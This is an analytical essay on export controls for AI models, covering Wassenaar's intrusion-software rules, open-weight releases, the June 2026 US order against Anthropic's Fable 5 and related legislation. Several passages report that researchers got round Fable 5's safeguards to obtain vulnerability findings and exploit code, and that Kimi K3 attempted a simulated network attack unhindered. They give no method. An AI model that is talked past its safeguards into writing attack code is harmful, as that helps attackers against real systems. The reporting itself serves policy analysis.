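In 2013 Wassenaar's members tried to control the spyware that police and intelligence agencies use. They defined intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'" or to defeat a device's protections, in order to extract or change data or make the device run instructions from outside. They listed systems that generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

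Security researchers objected that this described much of their own work (Bromley and Maletta, *Export Controls and Spyware*, 2025). To find weaknesses in a client's network, a tester attacks it with software that evades its defences. To convince a company that its product has a flaw, a researcher often sends a working demonstration. If the company is abroad, sending it could count as exporting controlled technology.

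A rule that BIS drafted in May 2015 showed how export controls could harm research. It would have required licences for every destination except Canada. A researcher who had found a dangerous flaw could have left users exposed while waiting for a licence. The deemed-export rule could also have applied to conversations with foreign colleagues in the same office. After strong protests, the government shelved the draft and asked Wassenaar to change its text.

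Other members resisted, and the 2016 talks produced only minor changes. In 2017 the members added notes that exempted the disclosure of vulnerabilities, responses to cyber incidents and software updates. The notes did not explicitly exempt tools for testing networks or exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). BIS adopted its own version in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule lets companies send most of these items to most countries without applying for a licence, but keeps tighter limits on sales to certain governments.

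The European figures suggest that the control did not overwhelm officials with applications. From 2015 to 2022, EU states reported between 7 and 25 licences or applications a year for intrusion-software systems, and in 2017 they refused 13. These numbers don't show how many researchers gave up on harmless work or never realised they needed a licence. Companies can also move work to countries outside Wassenaar, as the spyware firm Gamma Group reportedly did, though it is unclear whether export controls were the reason. Others may export products that the controls don't cover. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) mentions reports of companies exporting phone-searching tools that did not meet the listed technical criteria and so needed no licence.

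AI developers rarely send their closed weights to strangers to warn them of a flaw, so an entry limited to those weights would not cause the same trouble. An entry that also covered "technology" for developing the models could, because researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour exchange code, prompts and results across borders, and many of their findings would help someone build or modify a model. Drafters would need to exempt this work from the start, because repairs as slow as those to the 2013 text would leave an AI entry flawed for most of its useful life. The members took four years to repair that text, and the American rule took effect more than eight years after the original listing.

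### Models that anyone can download

The controls on encryption and intrusion software left published code largely unrestricted. A control-list entry for AI written in the usual way would do the same, since all four multilateral regimes have a public-domain exemption.

Developers have commercial reasons to publish. The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) points out that releasing the weights would let other organisations host and modify the model, and so spread it further than Moonshot could alone. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence that restricted sharing might take a model outside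 Wassenaar's public-domain exemption, but it would do little to stop an army from using a copy it had already downloaded.

Kimi K3 gives a fairly good idea of what such an army could get for free. Just before its release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its hacking ability on a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, measuring how far each model got towards a working attack (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at such tasks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most serious outcome was being able to run any code, which the American models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws on average and Kimi K3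 on none.

The two institutes also had the models carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. The two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

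These are preliminary results on a few tests. The simulated network had no defenders, and the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. The tests measured hacking, and the gap may be smaller in planning supplies or sorting intelligence reports, where an army might not need the best model. Still, the gap in July was large enough for secrecy to keep something valuable from a foreign army. That gap may not last. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports an AISI analysis that found the gap in cyber capability between open and closed models had shrunk in 2026.

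The argument for closing the exemption is that publishing a model supplies every army at once, including those under embargo, and the developer can't take the model back. The argument against is that universities and small companies need open models to study how AI works and to build on it, and that controls by one group of states don't stop others from publishing models. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting open weights for now and recommended monitoring the risks. Some Americans now want to ban Chinese open models, a dispute covered in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026), but a ban on domestic use would not keep those models from foreign armies.

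Governments might not need to rewrite the exemption, because a model is not in the public domain until someone releases it. The Dutch authorities took roughly this view in the case of Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had shown how a strain of bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. They made him apply for an export licence before he published. He received one but challenged the requirement in court, arguing that his paper was basic research and that its contents were already public. A Dutch court ruled against him in 2013, and an appeal court later dismissed his university's challenge because the licence had left it unharmed. German official guidance, by contrast, treats basic research as exempt because the constitution protects it. Two Wassenaar members could therefore disagree on whether the same AI entry lets a university post its model online.

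Requiring a license to publish a model would be the most direct way to restrict open models, but also the most damaging to research, since a government would have to approve a model before other scientists could examine it. Requiring a license to export closed weights would do research very little harm, because the companies that hold them already keep them secret and no student or conference depends on receiving a copy. States could enforce such an export rule fairly well against the few companies that train the largest models, but it would protect only the lead those models have over the ones anyone can download.

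## Which states could agree on controls, and what they do alone

American companies own most of the leading closed models, so the United States could protect much of that lead with its own licensing rule. A Wassenaar entry would commit other supplier states to controls as well. If the United States blocked the sale of a model to a foreign army, a company in another member state would need a licence to sell that army a similar one. But the 42 members would first have to agree on the entry's wording.

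### One objection is enough

Technical experts from the member states negotiate a proposal's wording before it reaches the plenary. Any government can then block it without publicly defending its reasons, because the talks are private.

Russia has often used this power. In a 2026 backgrounder, SIPRI describes Russia's vetoes of new list items as arguably the most significant challenge facing the export control regimes. Russia belongs to three of the four regimes, and Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. An AI entry would probably meet the same resistance. Many other members have sanctioned Russia over its war in Ukraine, so it has little reason to help them agree to withhold another technology.

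The United States, the natural sponsor of an AI entry, has also become less involved. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments". Other members could draft an entry without American help, but they would be defining products that mostly come from American companies.

The members still agree on some things. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of developments in 2025, reports that the regimes made incremental updates to their lists that year and continued technical discussions, so Russia evidently doesn't object to everything. But members can agree more easily on a new parameter for an infrared sensor than on a first entry for AI models. The Arrangement does not appear to have published any results from its 2026 plenary by early December.

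### Parallel controls by smaller groups

A growing number of states have adopted controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) that Wassenaar's members discussed but did not agree on. Export control specialists call such arrangements plurilateral. Each government writes much the same control into its own law, and the participating governments usually make trade with one another easier.

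In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed export controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other items, but let exporters send many of them without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This gave allies that wanted easier access to American products a reason to adopt such controls themselves. Britain and Canada also used national powers that year to control exports of quantum computers and some semiconductor technology.

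European Union states can legally do the same. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, a member state can control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights, and other member states can then apply that control to their own exporters. The EU can also update its common list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes an update that September, which added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. The update drew partly on the regimes' 2025 decisions and partly on additional commitments EU states had accepted within Wassenaar.

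These precedents mostly concern machines, chips and the technology for making them, so they provide little evidence about whether Canada or the EU would want to require export licences for AI models. They do show that willing governments can act despite a Russian veto. A small group of governments might be enough to control closed models, since so few countries have companies that train them.

Some members of the US Congress want to put more pressure on allies. Their bipartisan MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The United States needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation on this equipment because ASML and Tokyo Electron make machines that chip factories depend on. It needs less help with AI models, at least while the best ones are American. But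 an ally that had no say in a control would have less reason to stop its own companies from selling a substitute.

SIPRI is sceptical of replacing the regimes altogether. Commentators' proposals for new coordination bodies have gained little support, and SIPRI takes the survival of the old regimes as a sign of their unique role. This is a fair argument against abolishing Wassenaar but a weaker one against parallel controls, which governments have already adopted without founding a new organisation.

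SIPRI's other, more serious objection is that controls adopted outside the regimes disrupt the processes that members built over decades for evaluating technologies, sharing information and coordinating national rules. A parallel control on AI models would also have less influence on non-members than a Wassenaar control. A country that borrows the Wassenaar lists because they are an international standard might not want to copy a list that a few American allies drew up against China.

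### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States went much further than any of these agreements. Without consulting any multilateral regime, it restricted two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

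On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules don't restrict. The requirement applied to any foreign person anywhere, including in the United States, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

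The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but if these results are right, the order did not keep that particular ability from a foreign army.

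Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a broader reason, telling a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. The administration's position was that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

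Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The general public still had no access to Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

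### Is using a model an export?

When a customer in Toronto types a question to Fable 5, the model runs in a data centre and sends back text. The customer never receives the weights. To require a licence for this, the Commerce Department had to treat using a model as exporting it.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is the emerging-technologies section of the 2018 export control act, which allows interim controls. The second is a military-intelligence rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

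Both grounds were open to challenge. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Businesses had relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website. The department also treated the models themselves as controlled technology, apparently for the first time. That term covers only information "required" for some item, and Lutnick's letter didn't identify the item.

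The military-intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, but the order covered the whole world, so even an accountant in Canada needed a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the department regularly sends is-informed letters, usually about particular customers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

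Four House members, two from each party, raised similar doubts in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether officials had tested those models to the same standard.

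Controlling access has a good security argument behind it, whatever the law allows. A hacker who can have a model write attack code gets most of its value without holding the weights. A rule that covers only copies of the weights would still let a foreign army pay to use the model. Mayer Brown accepts that the government's fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis in the models' reported hacking abilities. Access is also much easier to take back than weights, since Anthropic could cut off every customer at once.

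The worldwide scope is harder to defend because it treated allies as the same kind of risk as adversaries. Axios reported that the shutdown created uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities it weakened. An allied government might conclude that it needs a say in such decisions, which would favour common rules, or it might equally decide to depend less on American models.

The order also shows a limit of any Wassenaar entry for model weights. An entry written in the usual way would apply when a company sent the weights abroad, but it might not apply when a foreign army used the model over the internet. The members would therefore also have to agree on a rule about access. If even American lawyers disagreed about whether access is an export, 42 governments would be unlikely to interpret the entry in the same way.

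Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds in the temporary category it once used for geospatial software. Developers would then know in advance which models the government was worried about. The question would also return to the Wassenaar Arrangement, because BIS could not extend such an entry without proposing the control there.

### Two bills to settle American authority

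Congress has considered separate bills on whether BIS can control AI models and whether it can control remote access. The ENFORCE Act of May 2024, which dealt with models, would have let the president require licences for exports of "covered" AI systems, including their weights, and for other activities by Americans that supported such systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) described the bill as giving BIS the authority to stop transfers to China, which implies that the sponsors thought existing law was inadequate.

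The bill's interim definition, reproduced in AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), covered AI systems that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, or that could foreseeably be modified to do so. Its examples were help with weapons of mass destruction, automated hacking and evading human control. Safeguards would not have exempted a system, so Fable 5 could have qualified even if nobody had bypassed its safeguards. The examples don't include targeting, surveillance or military planning, although the general wording might have covered them. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write a final definition.

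A House committee approved the bill 43 to 3 in May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315*, but it went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended.

The Remote Access Security Act would extend existing controls to remote access, meaning use over a network, when officials determine that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it has since been waiting in the Senate banking committee.

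The act's supporters have mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, but its wording is broader. Its House sponsor offered a version of it for another bill in June. That version, Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, covers a foreign person's network access to any "item" under American export jurisdiction. If a model counts as an item, the act could apply to people who use it online. But the act would not by itself decide whether a model is an item, which the ENFORCE Act would have done.

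A narrower provision, against Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, may pass sooner. Faisal reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill containing it, and two others on chips and chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill. The provision would not give BIS clear power over a foreign army's use of an American model. At the start of December, the legal basis for another order like the one in June was no more settled than before.

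### China's own controls

China is outside Wassenaar but already restricts some AI exports under its own law. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance therefore needed Chinese permission to include TikTok's recommendation algorithm in the sale.

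The restriction helped stall the sale, as did American courts, which blocked Trump's orders against TikTok. The restriction also gave Beijing a say in every later negotiation. When investors led by American firms took control of the US business in January 2026, ByteDance kept a minority stake and reportedly licensed the algorithm instead of selling it. A government can evidently control valuable AI software when a single large company owns it and needs official approval. However, the case has little to do with preventing a military build-up, because nobody valued the algorithm for military uses.

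On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 more specific AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would exempt technology that developers have already published in papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

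The Chinese draft would let a foreign customer use a restricted Chinese model online without an export licence, while the American order of June required a licence for that kind of use. China's approach is closer to what BIS told businesses before 2026 and to how Wassenaar treats software. The two governments also broadly agree that published technology should mostly stay outside export controls. These similarities could make it easier to write a common definition of restricted weights, but each government wants controls partly to protect its own lead over the other.

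### Would it help to admit China?

A Wassenaar entry would not bind Chinese companies. If members refused to sell a closed model to a foreign army, that army could look for a Chinese supplier or download a Chinese model whose weights are already public. Chinese cooperation would matter more as the American lead shrank.

China applied to join Wassenaar in the 2000s, but the application stalled because members worried about its proliferation record, and China then lost interest. SIPRI suggests that members could review the application now. It hopes that closer involvement would encourage China to align its national controls with the common lists and drop some of the restrictions it uses for retaliation. China has signalled that it values the regimes, and it already belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

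Membership would make AI controls harder to agree on because China would also have a veto. It could block entries covering the advanced systems it wants to buy, while the United States could block any that suited China. Members would also have to share information about exports and refusals with a government whose armed forces are the main target of American technology controls. SIPRI itself calls the idea "highly challenging" in present conditions.

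Like other non-members, China could apply the same rule without joining by copying the definition of restricted model weights into its own law, if it judged this served its interests. The October draft suggests that it is willing to license some AI exports, but on terms it sets itself.
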